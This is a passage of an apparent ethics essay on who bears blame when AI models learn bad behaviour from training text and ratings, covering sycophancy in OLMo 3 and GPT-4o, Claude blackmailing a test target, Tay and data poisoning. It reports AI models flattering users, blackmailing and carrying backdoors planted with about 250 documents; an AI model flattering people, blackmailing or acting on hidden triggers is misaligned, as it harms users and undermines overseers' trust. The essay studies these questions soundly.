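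Other AI models wrote the answers in these pairs. In 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model would usually write the better answer. It usually did, but it also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, its rate of giving in reached 35 percent. When they reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

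Nobody could have found the problem by reading the examples. Only 11 pairs in the collection involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those answers was sycophantic. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. The content of the pairs therefore discouraged sycophancy, so the kind of tilt that Shapira and colleagues describe cannot explain the result. The students seem instead to have picked up a slight difference between the two teachers that runs through all the teachers' answers.

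Blank and colleagues also tried to remove the examples responsible for the sycophancy. They ranked the pairs by how strongly each pushed the model toward sycophancy, using a method that had worked on another unwanted behavior, and deleted up to 60,000 of them. Sycophancy did not fall. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect, so the collection contained far more pairs than were needed to cause it.

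The contributors closest to the fault in this case were two AI models. The text and ratings that shaped those models came from people who can't have had OLMo 3 in mind. But a few people on the OLMo team chose which models to pair, and that choice is much easier to identify than a set of harmful examples. It was a reasonable choice, since the method produced better answers overall. With these findings, a developer can check beforehand whether the model that writes the preferred answers is also the more sycophantic one.

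Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and most of the sycophancy was already present after fine-tuning on example answers. They conclude that developers' selection of training data may be more responsible than human preferences. However, advanced models that had gone through preference training wrote many of those example answers, so raters may have contributed to the sycophancy indirectly.

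Both groups tested OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues saw the rate rise from 12 to 32 percent, while Yang and colleagues saw a rise from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, and their simulated user went on to supply arguments and citations, which may have swayed the model even before preference training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reconciliation in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They compared 13 versions of models from five families. Every model that had only been pretrained already tended to go along with a claim in the question, and gave it more weight when it came from a professor than from an unreliable speaker. Abandoning an answer because the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every version with further training. If this is right, web authors helped produce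 the first behavior, while the second depends mostly on the example answers and preferences that developers selected later.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 users' ratings contributed to a fault in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account, describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

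The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. This could have happened without users becoming any fonder of flattery, because OpenAI had changed how much their ratings counted.

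Thumbs ratings may also be especially biased, because users rate answers to their own questions, and someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from the person who wrote the request produce more sycophantic models than ratings from others, though they have not tested this.

Users contributed a second time before the release, when OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of them and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because users' response was positive. OpenAI now calls this "the wrong call" and writes of user feedback that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Its first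 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI is describing its own mistake, and outsiders cannot check the details. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders don't know how much the ratings contributed. Its account of the release decision is more convincing, because a company has little reason to invent warnings that it didn't act on. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that worries its testers, even if users like it.

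## Can it be wrong to add a share that makes no difference?

Any user who clicked thumbs-up on a flattering answer in early 2025 could say that ChatGPT would have turned out the same without that click. The author of a web story about a murderous robot could say much the same about the models trained on it. Philosophers have argued over this excuse for decades, mostly in connection with pollution, voting and meat. The excuse raises the *inefficacy problem*, the question of how an act can be wrong if the collective harm would have been as bad without it.

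### The excuse as an argument

Derek Parfit supplied the standard examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, Drops of Water, ten thousand men lie in the desert with intensely painful thirst. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart for the men to share equally. If everyone contributes, each man gets a pint. But a single pint split ten thousand ways gives each man about one drop, which seems too little to change how he feels.

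Harmless Torturers has the same structure, with a harm in place of a benefit. A victim is wired to a machine whose dial has a thousand settings, and each of a thousand torturers turns it up by one. No single turn raises the current enough for the victim to notice, yet by the end he is in agony. Each torturer can offer this defense:

1. A harm can make an act wrong only if the act made the harm worse or had some chance of doing so.
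2. No single turn of the dial had any chance of making the pain worse.
3. Therefore the pain does not make any of the turns wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but few people can accept it. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, sorts the replies into two kinds. Some philosophers deny premise 2 and argue that a single contribution does, or at least might, make a difference. Others grant that it cannot, but look for another reason not to contribute, and so reject premise 1.

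### Small chances of large effects

The best-known attack on premise 2 is Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, and the inefficacy problem is especially awkward for that view.

Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. If customers buy 67 in a day, no single purchase makes a difference, because the butcher would also have ordered two crates for 66. If they buy exactly 75, any one of them could have spared 25 chickens by buying something else. A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of shopping on a day when the purchase makes a difference, and on such a day it adds 25 chickens to the order. The *expected effect* of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Here that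 is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for every sale.

Suppose, more generally, that n people act, that together they do an amount of harm B and an amount of good g, and that each is equally likely to make the difference. Then

expected effect of one act = g/n − B/n

The act's expected value is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total good. For Kagan, that is enough to condemn the act, even though it will most likely do no harm.

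Kagan's 1/n is a probability, not each person's share of the responsibility. Kagan uses a rescue example to reject equal shares. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, dividing the credit equally means each saved five. The fifth rescuer could then justify joining even if it meant leaving someone else to die, although joining saved nobody.

The argument also assumes that customers don't know how many other people will buy. If a reliable informant tells a customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, the customer knows that a 67th purchase will do no harm, and Kagan accepts that the objection to making that purchase disappears.

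### Can a contribution be too small to matter?

Each turn of the torture machine's dial changes the current, but no turn seems to change the pain. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. If we ask the victim at each setting whether he is in pain, he says no at zero and yes by setting 1,000. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, he would give the same answer each time, so at least one turn must have changed how he felt.

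Nefsky answered this argument in 2011. It resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains does. Most people conclude that "heap" has no sharp boundary, and the same may be true of "in more pain". The victim's answers must change at some definite point, but Nefsky doubts that they track his sensations perfectly. A meter that displays only whole kilovolts could behave similarly. If someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, the display will at some moment jump from 0 to 1, but a vibration in the room, rather than the latest billionth, may have caused the jump at that moment.

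In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the meter example confuses whether the latest increase was needed with whether any increase was. The latest one may not have been, but given that particular vibration, there was some lowest voltage at which the display would have jumped, so one of the earlier increases was decisive. Chappell also argues that only people's descriptions are vague. The word "healthy" has no sharp boundary when applied to a fish population, but either each fish removed makes the population slightly less able to recover, or a few removals make it much less able. A commenter raised a harder case, in which two people share millions of gallons of water and one gets a single drop more. It is hard to believe that this is even slightly unfair, and Chappell admitted that the objection is stronger for fairness than for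 pain.

Barnett's *No Free Lunch* avoids the sorites paradox. Ten thousand thirsty travelers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint. The traveler at the bottom suggests that everyone else move down one step while she goes to the top. If a single drop never matters, nobody else loses anything and she gains almost a pint, so total suffering falls. But each canteen still has one traveler, so if they all feel thirst alike, total suffering should be unchanged. After ten thousand such moves, everyone is back in their original place, although each move supposedly reduced the total. The sensible conclusion is that a drop can matter.

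Barnett's argument is convincing, but the case of a language model is easier because it does not depend on whether pain can increase without being felt. A model's probability of choosing a bad action can change by any amount, while each actual choice is either bad or not. A text that raises the probability very slightly therefore has a very small chance of turning a good choice into a bad one. Kagan's butcher example is a case of the same kind.

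### Buffers

The chance may still be much smaller than Kagan's formula implies. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. Kagan's reasoning suggests that a buyer's expected effect is one extra shirt, which would require a 1 in 5,000 chance that the purchase brings the total to exactly 18,001. Given Richard's sales history, the chance is far lower. The unsold shirts act as a buffer, and Budolfson thinks that waste and spare stock do the same in real supply chains, so one shopper's decision hardly ever affects how much the farm produces.

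Training data can contain buffers too. Blank and colleagues needed only about 75,000 of their 125,000 Qwen pairs to make OLMo 3 fully sycophantic. If every pair had counted equally, leaving out the other 50,000 would have removed two-fifths of the effect. So the last pairs added much less than the average pair, and perhaps nothing.

A share that seems to make no difference may still make a very small one. A test with 1,000 questions cannot distinguish an effect of zero from an effect of one in a million, and a one-in-a-million effect can be important if a great many people use the model. Chappell's *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) calls the mistake of treating such a small effect as zero "rounding to zero".

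Chappell has two further replies to Budolfson. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) argues that buffers protect only people who can predict what everyone else will do. Richard's customers are predictable, but someone thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons has some reason to expect that others are thinking about it too. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) turns this into a dilemma by comparing the number of people who would have to change their behavior to get through the buffer with the number who would be willing to change if morality required it. If too few are willing, they are powerless even together, so it is no surprise that each is powerless alone. If enough are willing, none of them can be confident that the buffer will hold.

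If a model picks up a bad habit from any 1,000 pages that display it, and 5,000 authors have each published one such page, at least 4,001 of them would have had to hold back to prevent the habit. If only 300 would have been willing, those 300 could have achieved nothing, and on Chappell's reasoning they did nothing wrong by publishing. A number that low is realistic for web text, since much of it was online before anyone had a reason to hold back. The same reasoning excuses the unwilling authors less, because there were enough of them to prevent the habit and they would not have tried. The developer can prevent the habit without anyone's cooperation by deleting all 5,000 pages.

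Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, adds a difficulty that does not depend on effects being small. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist called George is considering a job developing chemical weapons. He knows that if he refuses, another chemist will take the job and do equivalent work. The work could have enormous consequences, but George's taking the job makes no difference to them, so expected effects cannot explain what is wrong with accepting. Journalists are often in George's position. If one of them declines to write up a lurid story about a chatbot, ten other outlets will run it, and the training data will contain about as much of it either way.

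### What one article might do

Suppose, as an illustration, that Kagan's formula applies to a web author. Dividing the 14-point difference among the roughly 46 million documents that Tice and colleagues' filter removed gives about three in a billion for an average article. If copies of the model make a billion comparable decisions, one article leads to about three bad choices on average. A popular model may well make a billion decisions of some kind, but few of them will offer an opportunity for sabotage or blackmail.

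Causing three bad choices would be something to answer for, but that number comes from an average, and one article's effect may differ from it. Imagine adding the 46 million articles to the training data one at a time. Each addition changes the model's behavior a little, and the changes must sum to 14 points, so the average change is three in a billion. An author who has no idea where the article comes in this sequence can reasonably use the average. But the other articles are there whether or not this one is, so the author's decision is responsible only for the last change. When the effect levels off, as it did with the Qwen pairs, the last change is smaller than the average.

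The average effect of contributions can also be the opposite of the effect of adding one more. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, mentions seminars as a case where contributions help at some levels and harm at others. Adding a fifth student improves a seminar, but adding a forty-first makes it worse. We therefore can't tell whether to admit another student from the average effect of those already there.

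Text about AI may work this way. By the same arithmetic, the average article accounts for about one bad choice per billion decisions in Tice and colleagues' finished models. But a thousand tokens about misbehaving AIs *prevented* about 15 bad choices per billion when the researchers added such text throughout training, and caused about 180 when they added it only in midtraining. Some of the difference may be due to chance, but an author cannot know in advance which figure applies, because that depends on how the developer arranges the training.

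Kagan's formula is of little use in that position. It works well when we are unsure whether an act will do harm but know that it won't do good instead. A customer buying a chicken knows that the purchase won't save one. An author writing about dangerous AI doesn't know whether the expected effect is harmful or beneficial, so it gives the author no reason to write or to refrain.

The formula also includes g, the good that the acts do. The article presumably informed or entertained some readers, and if it warned of a real danger, it may have led someone to run a test. Text about AI also helps the model answer questions on the subject and probably helps it learn how an AI is supposed to behave. If we blame the author for three bad choices in a billion, we should also credit the author for whatever the article contributed to the other choices.

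A modest benefit may be enough to justify a small contribution to a harm. Venkatesh cites an estimate by the philosopher John Broome that going for a drive in an SUV does about a dollar's worth of expected harm, and many drives are worth more than that to the driver. Nefsky is suspicious of this reasoning. If each torturer got a back massage for turning the dial, the massage might outweigh the tiny amount of pain that torturer added, and then every torturer would be acting acceptably. Chappell answers in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* that if each massage outweighs the pain its recipient adds, then all the massages together outweigh all the pain. The trade may still be wrong because one person suffers so that others can enjoy themselves, but that objection is to the unequal distribution and doesn't depend on how small each contribution is. The same holds for web writing. If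 the typical article does more good than harm, so do all of them together, and the people who still have a complaint are those who were harmed without sharing in the benefits.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is to reject premise 1. She argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping* sets out the conditions for an act to help in this sense. The act must be of a kind that could be part of what causes the outcome. When the person acts, it must also be possible that the outcome will occur, and possible that it will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in that way.

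A pint poured into the cart passes this test as long as nobody knows whether enough others will give. But if a parking meter is already paid up until six o'clock and parking is free after six, another coin fails the test as superfluous, because a lack of coins can no longer lead to a ticket.

Most web authors who consider holding back are in the position of the driver at the paid-up meter. Their restraint could help produce a better-behaved model only if enough other authors might hold back too. Millions of pages about treacherous AIs were already online by the time anyone suspected that such stories could teach models to be treacherous. A rater has a better chance of helping, because a project may have a few hundred raters, some of whom may resist flattery, and whether enough of them will do so is undecided while the work goes on.

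Fanciullo doubts the view itself. Suppose the other 9,999 pints come from machines, each as likely to release its water as a person would be to give it. If helping requires a possible shortage of other people's *acts*, your pint helps when your neighbors are people and is pointless when they are machines, although it does the same thing in both cases. Or suppose the neighbors are selfish people on a slippery floor, who may fall and spill their water into the cart by accident. Spilling is still something they do, so your pint helps. Fanciullo thinks that if it matters who or what the others are, it must be because of what they intend, and that Nefsky's account does not explain why. The same problem arises in AI training, where programs now supply many of the judgments that raters once did. It would be strange if a rater's careful work helped when the other ratings came from people but was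 a waste of time when they came from software.

Another criticism is that the helping view cannot rank acts that help, because it considers only whether they help and not how much. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, point out that people have to choose between causes, and that organizing a union usually does more good than arguing with hostile strangers on social media. They conclude that a reason to help should be as strong as the act's expected benefit. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, similarly holds that people are obligated to contribute only if they can raise the probability of success to an appropriate extent. With either amendment, applying the helping view to a web author again depends on the estimate of three in a billion, with all its uncertainties.

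### Taking part

Parfit suggested that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks what makes an act part of that set. A torturer whose turn of the dial made no difference can say that this turn was not among the acts that caused the harm.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who act together can each be accountable for the results, whether or not their own part changed anything. People act together when each intends to do their part in what they understand as roughly the same project, and each is then an "inclusive" author of what the group does. Suppose two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a bed of flowers by spreading the blanket over it. According to Kutz, the friend who fetched the drinks is not at fault but still owes the gardener some response,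 perhaps an apology or help with the cost, because the picnic belonged to both of them.

Nefsky objects that this kind of accountability is too weak to show that anyone acted wrongly, since the friend with the drinks did nothing wrong. One can reply on Kutz's behalf that the torturers, unlike the friends, know that their project is harmful. Nefsky grants that intuitions will differ about this. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) takes the objection further, arguing that it makes little sense to describe pouring in a pint as "doing my part" if the pint is useless to the project. If the point is only to express concern for the thirsty men, holding up a banner would do just as well.

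This objection works better against beneficial projects than against harmful ones. Giving water that helps no one is merely pointless, but someone who joins a beating still seems to wrong the victim, even if the beating would have been just as bad without them. Budolfson, who takes the inefficacy problem very seriously, accepts that joining a group assault is wrong even when it makes no difference, because it violates the victim's rights. Kutz's view is therefore most plausible where people knowingly join in something harmful.

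That leaves out almost all web authors. Kutz recognizes "unstructured" harms, such as the damage done by millions of drivers who have no common project, and the people who wrote a model's training text are at least as unconnected. A blogger and a novelist who wrote twenty years apart did not intend to do their parts in any joint project, including training a model.

Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren have tried to extend the idea of participation to people like these. On their view, anyone who adds to the quantity that causes the harm takes part in causing it, whatever they intend, so everyone who wrote a page in the training data would count as a participant. Nefsky's counterexample is a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. Three people want to feed two starving hikers. One has a five-dollar bill, one has a ten and one has a quarter. The bills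 buy three bars with or without the quarter, so its owner has no real reason to put it in, even though it adds to the money in the machine. Similarly, merely having a page in the training data is not a strong ground for blame.

Paid raters are much closer to what Kutz has in mind. They know that their judgments will train a model, they follow common instructions, and they accept money to do their part. If the model turns out to flatter users, a rater resembles the friend who fetched the drinks, because the aim was a helpful assistant and the flattery was an unwelcome side effect. The rater's accountability is mild, and might amount to telling the developer that the instructions seem to reward flattery, or helping to work out what went wrong. Even this presupposes that raters understand the project. Someone who compares pairs of answers for a contracting firm, without learning what the comparisons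 are for, shares very little of a project with those who know.

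## Which small contributors are at fault?

Even if it can be wrong to add a tiny share to a harm, the person who added it does not always deserve blame. Philosophers disagree about the details, but most accounts of blame include some version of these conditions:

- The person helped to bring the harm about.
- The person had control. They could have acted differently at a reasonable cost, and had some influence over whether the harm occurred.
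- The person knew that the act might contribute to such a harm, or should have known.
- The act was wrong, which means that the person had no adequate justification for it.

"Should have known" covers *culpable ignorance*. Ignorance excuses people only if they took reasonable steps to find out. In an example from Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), a doctor blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, unaware of the danger because they neglected to read a medical journal that explained it.

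A justification also differs from an excuse, as the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s. Someone who justifies an act says it was right in the circumstances, while someone who offers an excuse admits it was wrong but denies being fully to blame, perhaps because of exhaustion or threats.

Almost everyone whose text or ratings went into a model helped cause its behavior, so the other conditions for blame have to determine who is at fault.

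### The novelist

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew. Clarke died in 2008, years before anyone trained a large language model.

Clarke may well have helped cause such models' behavior. HAL is so famous that Tice and colleagues put the name on their list of terms to filter out. But reviewers, fans and people making jokes wrote much of the web's text about HAL, so Clarke's influence comes largely through other people's decisions to write about HAL.

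Clarke chose what to put in the novel but had no say in what software companies did with it half a century later. Living authors have had little more control. According to IFLScience, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that their works had gone into its models without permission or payment.

Clarke was not to blame for his ignorance either, because no amount of diligence in 1968 would have shown him that a story could one day be used to train a machine. He also did nothing wrong by writing the book, since novelists have no general duty to leave killers out of their work, and readers of *2001* can hardly mistake HAL's conduct for a recommendation.

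*The Conscience Fallacy* compares training to a speed bump, an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A speed bump keeps slowing cars long after the engineer who ordered it has left, and people's writing likewise keeps affecting what a model does. The comparison works for causation but not for blame, because the engineer wanted drivers to slow down, while Clarke did not want computers to kill. The paper itself notes that training sometimes produces behavior no contributor anticipated. It would hold people to account "according to their knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene", and Clarke had none of these.

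### Did Anthropic blame the public?

In May 2026 people argued over whether Anthropic had blamed writers like Clarke for Claude's blackmail. Its post on X had called internet text about evil AI the original source of the behavior. Ars Technica soon turned this into an accusation with the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Vermes, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, suggested that the company should take accountability "rather than simply blaming the sum output of humankind".

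Elon Musk asked on X, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. Musk added, "Maybe me too." Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, reported the exchange and counted the warnings of AI researchers and executives among the texts that had made Claude misbehave.

In Anthropic's defense, explaining what caused a behavior doesn't assign blame for it. Anthropic also criticized its own work. Kutasov and colleagues hold a gap in the company's safety training largely responsible for the behavior, and in their summary for general readers they describe that training as "failing to sufficiently discourage" it. In the same thread on X, which Vermes quotes, the company admitted that its later training "wasn't making it better".

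This defense is sound, but it does not fully answer the complaint. Every event has countless causes, and people tend to single out the one they think went wrong. If a gardener stops watering the plants and they die, we say the gardener's neglect killed them, although they would also have lived if a neighbor had watered them. When a company singles out web text as a cause of a fault in its product, many readers will hear an accusation even if the company did not intend one. Anthropic also had weaker evidence for this cause than for the gap in its training.

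The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) blames a collective "we". It concludes that Claude blackmailed Kyle, the target in the test, "because we wrote the script", and that the script is in the training data "because we put it there". But the first "we" refers to the many members of the public who wrote stories about evil computers, and the second refers only to the developers who put those stories in the training data.

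Six months before this dispute, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, warned that talk of personal responsibility can crowd out discussion of what companies and governments should do. Their examples concern users, who have been encouraged, for instance, to save energy by being less polite to chatbots. The worry applies even more strongly to web authors, who cannot withdraw what a finished model has already learned. But this objection concerns the effects of blaming individuals and does not show that individuals never deserve blame. Maitra and colleagues say they do not want to excuse individual misuse.

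### The researcher who has been warned

Unlike Clarke, a safety researcher who now publishes a detailed scenario of an AI deceiving its makers cannot plead ignorance. In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, drew attention to the problem in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a post written for the same community that produces many of these scenarios. Since then, Anthropic has said that such text matters, and Tice and colleagues have tested its effect.

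However, the researcher knows that such text can affect a model, but not that another page of it will do harm. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, extra documents about misbehaving AIs made the finished model better or worse depending on when the researchers used them. Turner has called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

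A researcher who cannot plead ignorance has not necessarily acted wrongly either. A doctor knows that a drug has side effects but prescribes it because the patient will probably be better off. The researcher needs the same kind of justification.

The blackmail scenario shows what such a justification could be. Anthropic invented the scenario, published the results and later used it to find the gap in its safety training. The publication is a text about a misbehaving AI, and it mentions Claude by name. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before it came out, so those models did not already know the scenario. Anthropic was therefore in the same position as the researcher, and its warning helped fix the problem it described.

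AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* offers a fuller defense. The group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean" of training data. By itself, this is an excuse that Parfit's torturers could also make, since each added too little pain to notice. But the group also argues that the good one more story does by getting people to think about the future of AI far outweighs its harm. That is a real justification because it doesn't require the harm to be zero.

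The group also argues that later training matters much more than pretraining. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude often cheats on its tasks. The model then cheated more, but further training aimed at its behavior removed most of the effect. The blackmail tests suggest that this is only partly reassuring, because later training can correct a tendency only in the kinds of situations it covers.

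A text may also have more influence than the average page. The group concedes in a footnote that if its scenario came true in enough detail, a future AI might identify itself as the AI in the story. One expert it consulted was more concerned about research papers that describe a named model's misconduct than about stories of AIs in general. The researcher in this example may write that kind of paper.

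Still, the researcher's silence would probably achieve little. So much text about dangerous AI is already online that a few authors could barely reduce it, and developers can filter it out or train against it. AI Futures Project compares relying on silence to getting into a self-driving car that picks its destination from everything people have ever written, and then begging the world not to mention Death Valley. If the researcher stayed silent, developers would also know less about what to test for, and the public would hear less about the failures of products that companies want to sell.

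Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) draws a different lesson, that the social return to "a positive world view" has never been higher. Tice and colleagues' experiments give little support to so broad a claim. The documents that most improved their models described AIs choosing to behave well, and other AI models wrote them. A developer can therefore produce as many as it wants, whether or not other people become more optimistic.

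The researcher's knowledge creates a modest duty of care. Before posting thousands of test transcripts about a named model, the researcher can ask web crawlers not to collect the files and mark them so that developers can recognize them. Publishing a clear warning isn't careless, but skipping these easy precautions would be slightly careless.

### The careless rater

A rater who clicks at random while billing for careful judgments is easier to fault. The rater decides where to click, usually knows that the ratings will train a model, and has agreed to do the work properly in return for pay.

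Working conditions may excuse a contributor. *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (Okolo and Tano, 2024) cites a 2023 investigation of Kenyan workers who labeled text for ChatGPT's content filters. The workers earned less than $2 an hour and labeled 150 to 250 graphic passages in each nine-hour shift. Even without breaks, they had only two to four minutes to read and classify each passage. Reports from Venezuela, Kenya and northern Africa describe delayed or incorrect payments, erratic schedules and heavy workloads.

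These reports are several years old, and the Kenyan workers were labeling disturbing text, not comparing a chatbot's answers. Some people who rate answers today are well-paid specialists, and the Kenyan workers' excuse doesn't apply to them.

Exhaustion and low pay also excuse carelessness in different ways. Exhaustion reduces control, because people cannot concentrate at will in the ninth hour of reading about violence. Low pay instead limits what the client can fairly expect, so a client who pays for ten seconds per comparison can expect only the care possible in ten seconds. Neither excuses a rater who sees that an answer recommends a lethal dose of a medicine and approves it anyway to save time. That rater has wronged the people who might follow the advice.

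Most careless clicks do less damage than this. Random errors largely cancel out, so a rater who clicks at random mainly wastes the developer's money. Shared biases are more dangerous, but they may come from raters who follow their instructions carefully. Okolo and Tano describe annotators who must sort people into American racial categories that do not fit the society they live in. If the resulting labels are wrong, the fault lies with whoever imposed the categories. That person's mistake also spreads further than any rater's. A skewed guideline affects all the ratings and then, as *The Conscience Fallacy* observes, reaches every copy of the model at once.

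Developers and their contractors can change these conditions. Okolo and Tano mention Karya, an initiative that began in 2021 and pays people in rural India 20 times the minimum wage for data work, and also provides royalties and training. A developer that buys ratings from exhausted people can foresee that some will be careless, so it shares the fault for the resulting errors.

### The user who joins a campaign

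In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the way young Americans talk, on Twitter. Tay learned from its conversations, and users, some of whom organized on the message board 4chan, deliberately taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks. It was soon praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of its worst messages repeated what users had told it to repeat, but it put others together itself.

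A user who sent Tay ten such messages was a small contributor, and Tay might have turned out just as badly without that user. But this user knew what the messages were for, wanted the result and could have stayed away without losing anything. Kutz's account of complicity fits such users well, because they knowingly did their part in a shared project that was meant to be offensive. They wronged the people whom Tay's messages abused, and the number of other participants doesn't excuse them.

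The participants were not equally guilty. Someone who recruited others did more than someone who sent one crude joke to see what would happen, and a user who probed Tay to report the weakness may have done nothing wrong.

Microsoft was also at fault, though this does not excuse the users. Two days after the release, the company's Peter Lee described a coordinated attack by a subset of users but accepted full responsibility for not having foreseen it. A company that lets strangers teach its product in public should expect some of them to teach it bad behavior, so the users' malice does not excuse Microsoft's oversight.

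### The person who plants documents

A person who plants harmful documents in training data may not need a crowd, as Tay's users did. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many planted documents it takes to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, even though the larger model had learned from more than 20 times as much text. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, the planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of the data.

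Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to corrupt. Anthropic notes that the backdoors in this study were simple and triggered only low-stakes behavior. Making a commercial model blackmail people would be a large step beyond that, and 250 documents may not be enough to do it.

Even so, someone who contributes very little text can have a large effect. The tiny average effect of the documents that Tice and colleagues filtered out may be a fair estimate for writers who were not trying to influence a model, but not for someone who was.

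Someone who plants documents to cause harm meets every condition for blame. The problem of many hands hardly arises, because one person can write 250 documents. If the developer's filters catch them all, that person has caused no harm but still deserves blame for trying. The researchers in the 2025 study also planted documents, but in the training data of their own models and to warn others.

A large effect is not evidence of guilt, however. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of OpenAI's models responded bizarrely when asked to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". It was the username of someone on a Reddit forum where people counted together as high as they could. The name had apparently appeared often enough in one body of text to become a token of its own, but so rarely in the training data that the models never learned how to use it. The user had a disproportionate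 effect on these models but did nothing wrong by joining in the counting.

After the 2025 finding, a developer that copies text from the open web without looking for planted documents can no longer argue in its defense that nobody knew a few hundred of them could affect a model.

### Responsibility without fault

By this standard, most small contributors are blameless, and a model might do serious harm even though no individual did anything seriously wrong. The philosopher Luciano Floridi's *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) is about such cases, in which many morally neutral acts combine to cause harm. Floridi proposes that everyone who helped cause the harm should, by default, bear full moral responsibility for it, whatever they intended. Contributors can be people, programs or groups of both, and the default can be overridden for good reason.

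Floridi adapts this from three ideas. Back-propagation sends an error backward through a neural network to adjust the connections that produced it. Strict liability is the legal rule that makes some people pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Common knowledge here means that everyone in the network knows the rule and knows that the others know it. People who expect to be held responsible for the whole result have a reason to be careful and to make sure that the others are careful too.

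The obvious objection is that Floridi's rule no longer assigns blame, because blaming people means holding that they fell short in some way, and the rule can apply to people who did not. If we call Clarke fully responsible for Claude's blackmail while admitting that he did nothing wrong, we either say nothing about his conduct or insult him unfairly. Floridi can accept much of this, since the proposal is meant to make networks produce better results and does not depend on anyone's intentions. The proposal is then a rule about who must help put things right, and we should judge it by how well it works.

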